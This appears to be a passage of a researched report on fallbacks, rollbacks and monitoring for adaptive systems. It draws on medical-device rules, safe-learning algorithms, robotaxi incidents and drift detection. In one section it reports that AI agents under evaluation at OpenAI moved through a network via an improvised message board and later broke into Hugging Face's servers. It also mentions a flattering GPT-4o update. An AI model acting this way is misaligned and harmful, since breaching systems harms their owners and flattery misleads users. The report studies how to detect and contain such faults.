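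A maker can fill this gap with its own rule. For example, the monitor's maker could have clinicians review a sample of cases every week, and restore the previous version if the share of episodes detected falls below 87%. It would need to decide beforehand how many missed episodes are enough evidence to act on, because each one is a patient who deteriorated without setting off an alarm.

The FDA is also willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. But as of late 2024 the agency had not authorised any adaptive device, so there was little experience of how well such limits work.

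### The European rules

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Article 15 names backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make these systems robust. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

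Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. Only people who receive loans produce repayment records, so the model gets little of the data that would correct it. If the few loans in the district happen to go badly, the model may become even stricter. A limit on the size of each update would not prevent this, since the model could still become slightly stricter every month.

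Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial when the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA reviews every plan itself, while many providers of stand-alone systems in Europe carry out their own assessments.

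Article 15's duties do not yet apply. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into other products has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA, and these products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

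### Experimenting on a budget

Learning theorists apply limits to individual decisions. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. It has to try unfamiliar options to find out whether they are better, and some will be worse. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants a more profitable website design but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point.

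They require the learner's total reward to satisfy, after every round t,

total reward ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned in t rounds

where α is the share that the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the total exceeds this floor is the learner's budget for experiments.

Suppose the baseline earns a sure 1 per round and α is 0.1. Over 100 rounds the baseline would earn 100, so the floor is 90. In the worst case, where every experiment earns nothing, the learner can run only 10 experiments. It cannot run them all at the start, because the limit applies after every round. Each baseline round adds 0.1 to the budget and each failed experiment subtracts 0.9, so the learner needs nine baseline rounds to offset one failure. It can experiment in rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on. An option that earns 0.8 reduces the budget by only 0.1, which would allow experiments in half of all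 rounds, and an option that earns 0.9 or more does not reduce it.

The difficulty is that the learner does not know in advance what a new option earns. A simple method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, uses the baseline until the budget covers everything a standard learning algorithm is likely to lose. If that is 500, the learner needs 5,000 rounds on the baseline before its first experiment. Their better method, Conservative UCB, decides again in every round:

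1. It calculates a range for each option that very probably contains the option's true average reward.
2. It picks the most promising option, which is the one whose range has the highest upper end.
3. It works out what its total would be if every choice so far, including this one, were worth only the lower end of its range.
4. If that total is at least the floor, it tries the promising option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

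Regret is the reward an algorithm loses while learning, compared with always choosing the best option. When the baseline earns 1, BudgetFirst multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly 1/α, which is ten here. Conservative UCB adds a roughly fixed penalty to the ordinary regret, and Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid such a penalty altogether.

However, a limit on the total does not protect each person affected. After 1,000 baseline rounds the budget is 100, which would allow 111 worthless rounds in a row. A website can tolerate that, but giving 1,000 earlier patients the usual care does not make up for treating 111 badly. In medicine, the limit would have to apply to each patient. Wu and colleagues' main analysis also concerns expected rewards, so an unlucky run could fall below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the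 limit to the rewards actually received, which is stricter but still lets the learner build up its budget and use it all at once.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Sometimes even a limited experiment is too risky or would take years to produce a result. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) train a new policy using only records of an old one's behavior. They want the new policy, with high probability, to perform at least about as well as the old one.

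Rare actions are the main danger in learning from records. If doctors tried a treatment twice and both patients recovered, the records show a success rate of 100%, and a naive learner will prescribe it to everyone. Laroche and colleagues' method counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the old policy did. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action that looks best.

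Here is an invented example with a threshold of 50:

| Action | Times in the records | Average reward in the records | Old policy | Naive learner | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 380 | 0.7 | 38% | 0% | 98% |
| C | 20 | 0.9 | 2% | 100% | 2% |

The new policy ignores C's high average because it rests on only 20 cases, and still improves by moving from A to B. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can choose a rare action less often than the old policy did, but never more often. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump's fallback has the same one-way limit. The variant lacks the mathematical guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer and usually performed better.

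The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. An earlier result, which Laroche and colleagues build on, gives the number of times that every action must appear in every situation before a naive learner is safe:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)

V is the largest possible total reward, ζ is the loss people will accept, γ is the weight given to later rewards, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If a grid has 25 squares and four possible moves, and V = 1, ζ = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, each move would have to appear about 8.2 million times in each square.

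Copying the old policy requires fewer records because engineers can choose the threshold themselves. But the theorem for the new method gives only a weak guarantee when the threshold is low. With a threshold of 50 on the same grid, its bound on how much worse the new policy can be is about 81, minus any estimated improvement, although no policy could be worse by more than 2.

The better evidence comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated a random set of records, trained a policy on it with each of several methods, and measured how well each policy did. They repeated this 100,000 times and compared both the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs, since a method that is good on average may occasionally fail badly. On randomly generated problems, their method beat the existing ones on both measures. They also adapted it to a neural network on a navigation task.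 All of these experiments were simulations, and each new policy was tested in the same environment that had produced its records.

The method requires the old policy, which may exist only in the habits of the people who made the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, give dialogue systems, drug tests and crop management as examples. They estimate the old policy from the records and prove that a guarantee relative to the true policy still holds. In their experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly.

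### When the answer is to change nothing

Another approach is to let the learner search freely and then test what it finds. In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed algorithms that choose a candidate using part of the data and test it on the rest. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the candidate meets the safety requirement, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The operator can then keep the existing policy, much as a device maker does when an update fails the criteria in its plan.

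How often this happens depends on the amount of data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people want 95% confidence that a candidate beats a baseline whose average is known. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts √(ln 20 / 2n) from the candidate's average over n test cases. If the candidate does better by 0.06 in the test, 417 cases are enough. If it does better by only 0.01, it takes 14,979 cases. Small improvements are therefore much harder to approve than large ones, even when they are real.

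Testing a new policy takes even more data if the only test cases come from the old one. A common technique gives more weight to records in which the old policy acted as the new one would. If the two policies agree on half of all decisions, only about one in 1,024 sequences of ten decisions will match throughout. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data needed for this kind of test grows exponentially with the number of steps.

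A safety test can also be so strict that nothing passes. Two of the rival methods in Laroche and colleagues' experiments came with their own tests, which no new policy ever passed. An operator who followed these tests would have kept the old policy in all 100,000 runs, which is safe but makes the learning pointless.

### What the limits cost

The most common objection to limits is that they slow useful learning. In the bandit example, the slowdown depends on how much better the new option is. Suppose its rewards average 1.5 but vary by about 1 from round to round. With Wu and colleagues' simplest formula for the ranges and 95% confidence, and assuming the results stay close to their average, the learner has to use the baseline for about 106 rounds in total before it has enough evidence to choose the new option every time. If the new option averages only 1.1, the learner needs about 500 baseline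 rounds.

A busy website gets through 500 rounds in seconds, while a clinic that treats 100 patients a year for some condition would need five years. The same limit can therefore make little difference to one organisation and be unworkable for another, and mistakes often matter most in organisations with few cases.

Developers can loosen the limit. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats α as the manager's choice of how much risk to take. At α = 0.01, the learner in the earlier example would need 99 baseline rounds to offset each failed experiment, instead of nine. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a gradual rule that lets the policy change more where the data are better. The paper proves that this is still safe, and it allows more learning than copying the old policy outright.

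Limits can also delay repairs. Suppose the patient monitor turns out to miss episodes in people with pacemakers, and the fix is to give the model a new kind of input that the plan does not mention. The maker would probably have to apply to the FDA before releasing the fix. If the original version had the same fault, rolling back would not help, and the maker could only warn hospitals or restrict the device's use in the meantime.

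### When the baseline gets worse

Every method here compares the new system with an old one, and the old one's performance may decline. Suppose the original patient monitor detected 90% of episodes when the FDA authorised it, but now detects only 84% because today's patients are older and sicker. A new version that detects 81% is within three points of the original's current rate, so it could pass if the comparison were the only test, even though it misses almost twice as many episodes as the original did at first.

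A fixed minimum of 87% would catch this decline, but the original version would fail it too, leaving the maker with no acceptable version to return to. Both checks are useful because comparing the versions shows whether the update made things worse, and the fixed minimum shows whether the device is still good enough. The FDA asks makers how they will replace old test data with newer data so that the results represent current patients. Without newer data, neither check would detect the decline.

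Conservative bandits have the same weakness when they treat the baseline's reward as a known constant. If the baseline's true reward falls from 1 to 0.7, the learner still records a reward of 1 for each baseline round and adds 0.1 to its budget, even though the round falls 0.2 short of the original floor of 0.9. Some versions estimate the baseline's reward from data, but an average over several years will respond slowly to a recent fall.

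The new policy copies the old one most in situations with the fewest records, where people also know least about how well the old policy works. The new policy may be no worse than the old one there, but nobody has shown that it is good.

### Changes that nobody measured

A system can stay within every limit and still change in a way that matters. In the FDA's scenario, the monitor that learned to predict instability had the same false alarm rate and sensitivity as before, and the maker happened to notice the new ability. If the model had become worse at something outside those two measurements, the figures would not have shown it. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update had a similar gap.

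An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose 5% of episodes occur in patients with a rare heart condition, and the original monitor detects 90% of episodes both in these patients and in everyone else. After retraining, it detects 60% in patients with the condition and 91% in the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 60% = 89.5%, well within the three-point margin. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will evaluate separately, but the maker has to think of the right group before it can test the monitor on that group.

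Limits on behaviour protect better against unexpected changes than limits on scores. Laroche and colleagues' method fixes how often the policy may take a rarely recorded action, regardless of its score, so it prevents some changes that nobody thought to measure. The method relies on counting how often each situation has occurred. Almost every conversation with a chatbot is new, so a developer would first have to decide which conversations are similar enough to count together. If the developer grouped a question about stopping a medicine with other health questions, the count would be high and the model would be free to change its answer.

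## The case for keeping the system running in a reduced form

The fallback for a car travelling at 65 mph has to keep driving, at least briefly, and choose where to stop. Stopping where the car is may cause a crash, and so may an attempt to reach the roadside. Unlike a spacecraft, which can enter safe mode and wait for help, the car has no state that is safe in every situation.

### The minimal risk condition

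Engineers use "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that the car should reach and "minimal risk manoeuvre" for the way it gets there. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the first term, requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition", according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

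EU rules require the manoeuvre when a car can no longer drive itself, gets stuck, or reaches the limits of its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for). *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists almost 30 possible causes, including power failure, flash ice and a passenger grabbing the controls. The car may move off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. The rules give almost no detail about what to do if the cause remains, although the car may have stopped somewhere dangerous.

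### Stopping in lane, pulling over and driving on

Stopping in lane requires little more than working brakes, but other drivers have to react in time. A driver behind who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 37 m to stop from 25 mph and about 133 m from 65 mph. Kröger and Brettin therefore consider stopping in a motorway lane usually unsafe and stopping on a city street less critical.

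When a driverless car stops in a city, the greater harm may come to people who need the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In one, a driverless car stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away.

Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must be able to steer and detect what is around it, and there must be room. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

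A car can also drive on slowly to an exit or car park. Engineers call this limping. It avoids stopping in a bad place but keeps a faulty car moving for longer. Kröger and Brettin warn that a remote operator could lose the connection on the way, or that the car could swerve into the next lane.

| Response | What must still work | When it is the worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes | In fast traffic, or in the path of an ambulance |
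| Pull over | Brakes, steering, and a view of the surroundings | When somebody is under or beside the car, or the roadside has no room |
| Drive on slowly | All of these for several minutes, and often a radio link | When the fault affects the sensors, brakes or steering |

Any response can be the worst one in some situations, so a car that always responds in the same way will sometimes do harm. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

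### Building a car that can keep driving

When an important part breaks, a fail-safe machine stops, while a fail-operational machine can continue its essential functions. A car needs to be fail-operational to reach the roadside. The car's designers have to provide a second power supply and a second way to work the brakes and steering. They may also add another computer with a simpler driving program, which can follow a lane and pull over but cannot complete an ordinary trip. This backup has to do more than the backup in the Simplex designs that only brake for obstacles.

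Duplicating parts helps only if they fail separately. Suppose each of a car's two power supplies fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the car loses both on one trip in 100 million. If 1% of failures disable both supplies, for example because water gets into a shared compartment, it loses both on about one trip in a million, 100 times as often. Kröger and Brettin recommend giving the two supplies different designs, as nuclear power stations do with their emergency diesel generators.

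The car also needs a response for each degree of damage. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, used five levels. An engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators describes them:

| Level | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs service | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, within tolerable limits | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns to base |
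| 3 | Enough to put its driving ability at risk | Pulls over, parks and turns on its hazard lights |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Uses the secondary system to slow down and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car keeps as much of its ability as the fault allows and stops in its lane only as a last resort. But these fallback levels cover only failures the car can recognise, and in Cruise's most serious accident every part was working.

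### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began to brake, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.

Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, traced the second movement to a series of errors:

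1. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors could see little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly concluded that she was beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.
2. It therefore chose to pull over into the outermost lane. If it had recognised a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.
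3. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.
4. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement, and one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the incident. The fallback worked as designed but used false information about the pedestrian's location. A crude check on the wheels, which did not require understanding the scene, ended the dragging. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

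A camera on the left side of the car had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have had to get their permission before moving. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting a few seconds would have done little harm.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving system and describes an update that would have kept the car still. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so more road testing might well have missed the problem.

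### The San Francisco power cut

In the Cruise collision, the car should have stayed where it was. Two years later, in the same city, staying put was the problem.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

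Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic.

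A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They keep up with 30 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Waymo has not published the real figures, and its representatives declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

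Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the others, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars. It reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

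Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that the company can also tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power, which lets cars there cross dark intersections without sending a request. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check and relies more on each car's software.

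### When the whole fleet falls back at once

One car waiting at an intersection is a minor nuisance. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 makes one two-minute stop a day, at a random time. On average, about one car is stopped at any moment. If a power cut stops a quarter of the fleet at once, 200 cars are stopped in the same part of the city, and they all need help from the same remote staff.

During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. A safety analysis of a single car would miss this, because it assumes that the road around the car is clear and help is available. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

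Pulling over does not solve the problem either, because a road shoulder that is safe for one car may not have room for several. Tandon and colleagues describe how about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of stationary cars after an earthquake, flood or fire, when emergency crews would most need the roads.

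An operator therefore needs a fallback for the fleet as well as one for each car. The operator could limit how many cars enter an area, stop sending more when the queue for remote help reaches a set length, and reserve parking places so that cars don't all head for the same kerb. Waymo did some of this on the night of the power cut, but not until almost an hour after requests began to surge.

### Closing part of the map

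An operator can also limit where its cars drive. This suits a fault that appears only in certain places, because the cars can keep working everywhere else.

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Rides on city streets continued. The ban will remain until Waymo shows the department it has corrected the problem.

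A restriction like this is a good fallback in several ways. It needs no new driving software, anybody can check whether a car is on a freeway, and it removes the situations in which a stop in lane is most dangerous. But this one was slow, coming six days after the first incident. It is also adequate only if the fault is confined to freeways, and city streets have construction zones too. The department had restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the incursions recurred despite that restriction and Waymo's fixes.

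Emergencies require faster limits on where a system operates. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

Cars also need to respect such boundaries themselves, and a monitor that checks only for collisions will not ensure that they do. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested simulated cars with faulty route commands, some of which led into restricted areas. Without a monitor, cars entered a restricted area in 31% of runs and completed their trips correctly in 44%. Adding a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety changed neither figure.

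Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicted whether each command would break the rules of the trip. If it would, the car stayed in its lane and slowed down instead. Entries into restricted areas fell to 15%, and correct trips rose to 73%. With a monitor that checked only the car's current position, no more than 44% of trips were correct, because it often acted too late. The tests used a simple simulator, with 108 runs per method.

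### The argument for a simple stop

Some engineers would rather have the car just brake. A fallback that chooses between manoeuvres has to interpret the scene, which is the hardest part of driving and the part most likely to have already failed. Nobody can test such a fallback in every situation, and Sha's argument about complexity suggests it will contain more faults than a program that only applies the brakes.

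A reduced system is also likely to share the main system's errors. The Cruise car's pull-over maneuver relied on its existing sensors and map, and both gave it wrong information. A second computer would not have helped if it had received the same information. A rule that the car must stay still after hitting anything would have prevented the dragging, even though the car had the pedestrian's position wrong.

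But the same rule would leave a car in a freeway lane after a minor scrape, and the power cut shows what can happen when many cars wait in the road. Supporters of the simple stop can answer that these cars should not have been there. Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest letting a car drive only where its fallback would end in an acceptable state. A company could then keep the simple fallback and give up freeways, narrow streets near fire stations, and any area with more cars than its remote staff can handle. This would reduce the service but keep the fallback easier to verify, which is probably the better choice for a new system with little road experience.

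### Measuring the harm

The better fallback for a given use is the one that causes less harm per event. Suppose that, after a minor collision in a city, pulling over prevents one injury per 1,000 events compared with stopping in lane, but causes an extra injury half the time when somebody is trapped under the car. Pulling over is then better only if the car overlooks a trapped person in fewer than about one collision in 500. On a freeway, where pulling over might prevent 20 injuries per 1,000 events, that threshold would rise to about one in 26. Software that is good enough for freeways could therefore be too dangerous for city streets.

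These numbers are invented because the real ones are mostly unavailable. The power cut allows one rough estimate, since at least three cars hindered emergency services in 1,593 long stops, or about two per 1,000. A useful record would give a similar rate for every fallback, broken down by manoeuvre, road type and number of cars stopped nearby, and would include injuries and delays to other people.

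California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential and released its figures for the power cut as an exception. The two-minute threshold would also miss harm done during a manoeuvre, such as the Cruise car's second movement, which lasted seven seconds.

Even with complete records, a simple comparison between stopping in lane and pulling over would make stopping look worse than it is, because cars tend to stop in lane when they are too badly damaged to pull over. Companies could correct for this by simulating each event with the other manoeuvre, though a simulator that got the pedestrian's position wrong, as Cruise's software did, would produce the wrong result.

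To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pull-over in 10,000 injures somebody, a company would need about 30,000 pull-overs without an injury. A small fleet may never make that many, so its operator may have to rely largely on argument and simulation to choose a fallback.

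## Whether the system can tell when to revert

A fallback prevents harm only if it starts in time, and people disagree about what should trigger it. Aircraft and robotics engineers mostly prefer automatic alarms tied to physical limits, while AI laboratories rely more on staff who weigh test results against users' reports.

An automatic alarm can act within milliseconds and works even when the person in charge is unconscious, but it responds only to what somebody decided to measure. People can notice harms that nobody anticipated, as when OpenAI testers found the GPT-4o update slightly off, but they are slower and may have reasons to wait.

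OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which staff first used internally. This use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access.

In the other case, on 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents that OpenAI was evaluating, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Despite the alert, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

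### What each kind of monitor can detect

| Monitor | It raises an alarm when | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A measurement approaches a set limit | A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything |
| Check for unfamiliar inputs | Inputs look unlike the training data | A bad update that mishandles ordinary questions |
| Drift statistic | An average moves and does not return | Harm to a group too small to affect the average |
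| Comparison group | Users of the new version fare worse than users of the old one | A fault that both versions share |
| Complaints | More users than usual report problems | Flattery that users enjoy |

Physical limits, such as those in a Simplex system's switching rule, work no matter how a learned controller reaches its decisions. For an AI agent, an operator can set similar limits on anything a program can count, such as money spent or files deleted.

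Checks for unfamiliar inputs usually rely on the model's own uncertainty or on its internal representation of the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is reliable. A model trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If a photograph of an aeroplane contains some of these features, the model may confidently label it a cat. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove the problem, because the training still teaches the model to separate cats from dogs. Zheng and colleagues want components to report "unknown" when they are too uncertain, but this would not help with a confident mistake like this one.

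Researchers often score these checks by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input above a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports scores that varied widely for models that work with program code. One kind of shift made the models substantially worse, yet every detector for classification tasks scored below 59% on it. For generation tasks under a different shift, one detector scored 99% in an offline analysis. An operator who had tested only on the second kind of shift would trust the monitor far too much.

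Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a detector meant to flag only the input shifts that reduce accuracy, for models that make predictions from tables of data. In two controlled tests, the detector's AUROC rose smoothly from 50% with no shift to 100% with a catastrophic one. Small harmless shifts rarely set it off, but large ones still did. If every alarm caused a rollback, the operator would sometimes withdraw a model that was working well.

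A more basic limitation for adaptive AI is that these checks monitor the model's inputs and cannot detect a change in the model itself. After the GPT-4o update, for example, the model had changed, but people were asking the same sorts of questions as the week before.

### Detecting a slow decline

One day's figures are often too noisy to reveal a small decline, so statisticians add up small deviations over many days. The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), it takes the form

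S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − δ), starting from S₀ = 0

where x_t is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average, and δ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h, and S then returns to zero.

Suppose 1.0% of a chatbot's users complain on a normal day, δ is 0.1 percentage points, and h is 0.5. If the rate rises to 1.2%, S grows by an average of 0.1 a day and reaches the threshold after about five days. If the rate rises to 1.6%, S reaches it in one day. A simple alarm set at 1.5% would catch the larger rise but would catch the smaller one only if chance fluctuations pushed the daily rate that high.

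Two figures describe how well such a monitor works. The average run length is the expected time between false alarms, and the detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold, h, increases both, but not equally. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) cites a classic result for the case in which engineers know exactly how the data behave before and after the change. If the monitor adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is under the "after" pattern than the "before" pattern, the average run length is at least about e^h, while the delay grows only in proportion to h.

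Raising h from 5 to 10 therefore roughly doubles the delay, but it lengthens the guaranteed average time between false alarms from about 150 observations to about 22,000. With one observation a day, that is an increase from five months to 60 years.

Few operators know in advance what a fault will look like, and detection is much worse without that knowledge. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used CUSUM on synthetic medical data to watch for growing differences in error rates between groups of patients. Over 48 runs, the monitor raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. The monitor's mistakes depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one set of patients does not transfer to another, so one hospital could not rely on a setting that worked at another.

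Default settings can also make a monitor useless. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with five common drift detectors on one income dataset. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, which compares histograms of old and new data, raised an alarm on all 30 days although nothing had changed. With 150 records a day it raised false alarms on about 12 days, and with 300 it raised none.

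The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, averaged less than half a day of false alarms in the same period and detected the strongest drift on up to 90% of days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost none of the drift that Singh introduced. It raised just as few false alarms, however, so an engineer could not have told the two detectors apart in normal operation.

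Monitoring more quantities at once produces more false alarms. If a model has 14 inputs and each has its own daily test with a 5% false alarm rate, at least one test will raise a false alarm on 51% of days (1 − 0.95^14), assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 14 brings the combined false alarm rate back to about 5%, but each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that drift detectors most often compare new data with the average of all data so far, including the newest. A slow decline lowers that average, which hides part of the decline. The paper instead monitors calibration, meaning whether events that a model rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is closer to what an operator cares about, but it requires the true outcomes, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower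 repaid.

Monitoring the model's output avoids that wait. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way for customers to monitor a model from outside. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single word fragment from each of 189 services that run language models and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its options. They compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. In a separate test with known changes, the method scored an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two alternatives. The method detects that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse.

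### How many users a comparison needs

To compare two versions in a staged rollout, the developer needs a number of users in each group that is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who complain about the old and new versions. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

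Detecting a rise in the complaint rate from 1.0% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 users in each group. If the rate doubles to 2.0%, about 2,300 are enough. But if the fault doubles complaints only among the 5% of users who write in a particular language, the overall rate rises from 1.0% to just 1.05%, and detecting that takes about 640,000 users in each group. A trial on 100,000 people would probably miss the fault unless the developer examined that language separately.

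The formula assumes the team checks the result once. If the team checks ten times during the trial and reacts to the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Methods such as CUSUM allow for repeated checking, and a team that wants to check every day should use one.

Without a comparison group, the developer has to notice when complaints rise above their usual level. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August.

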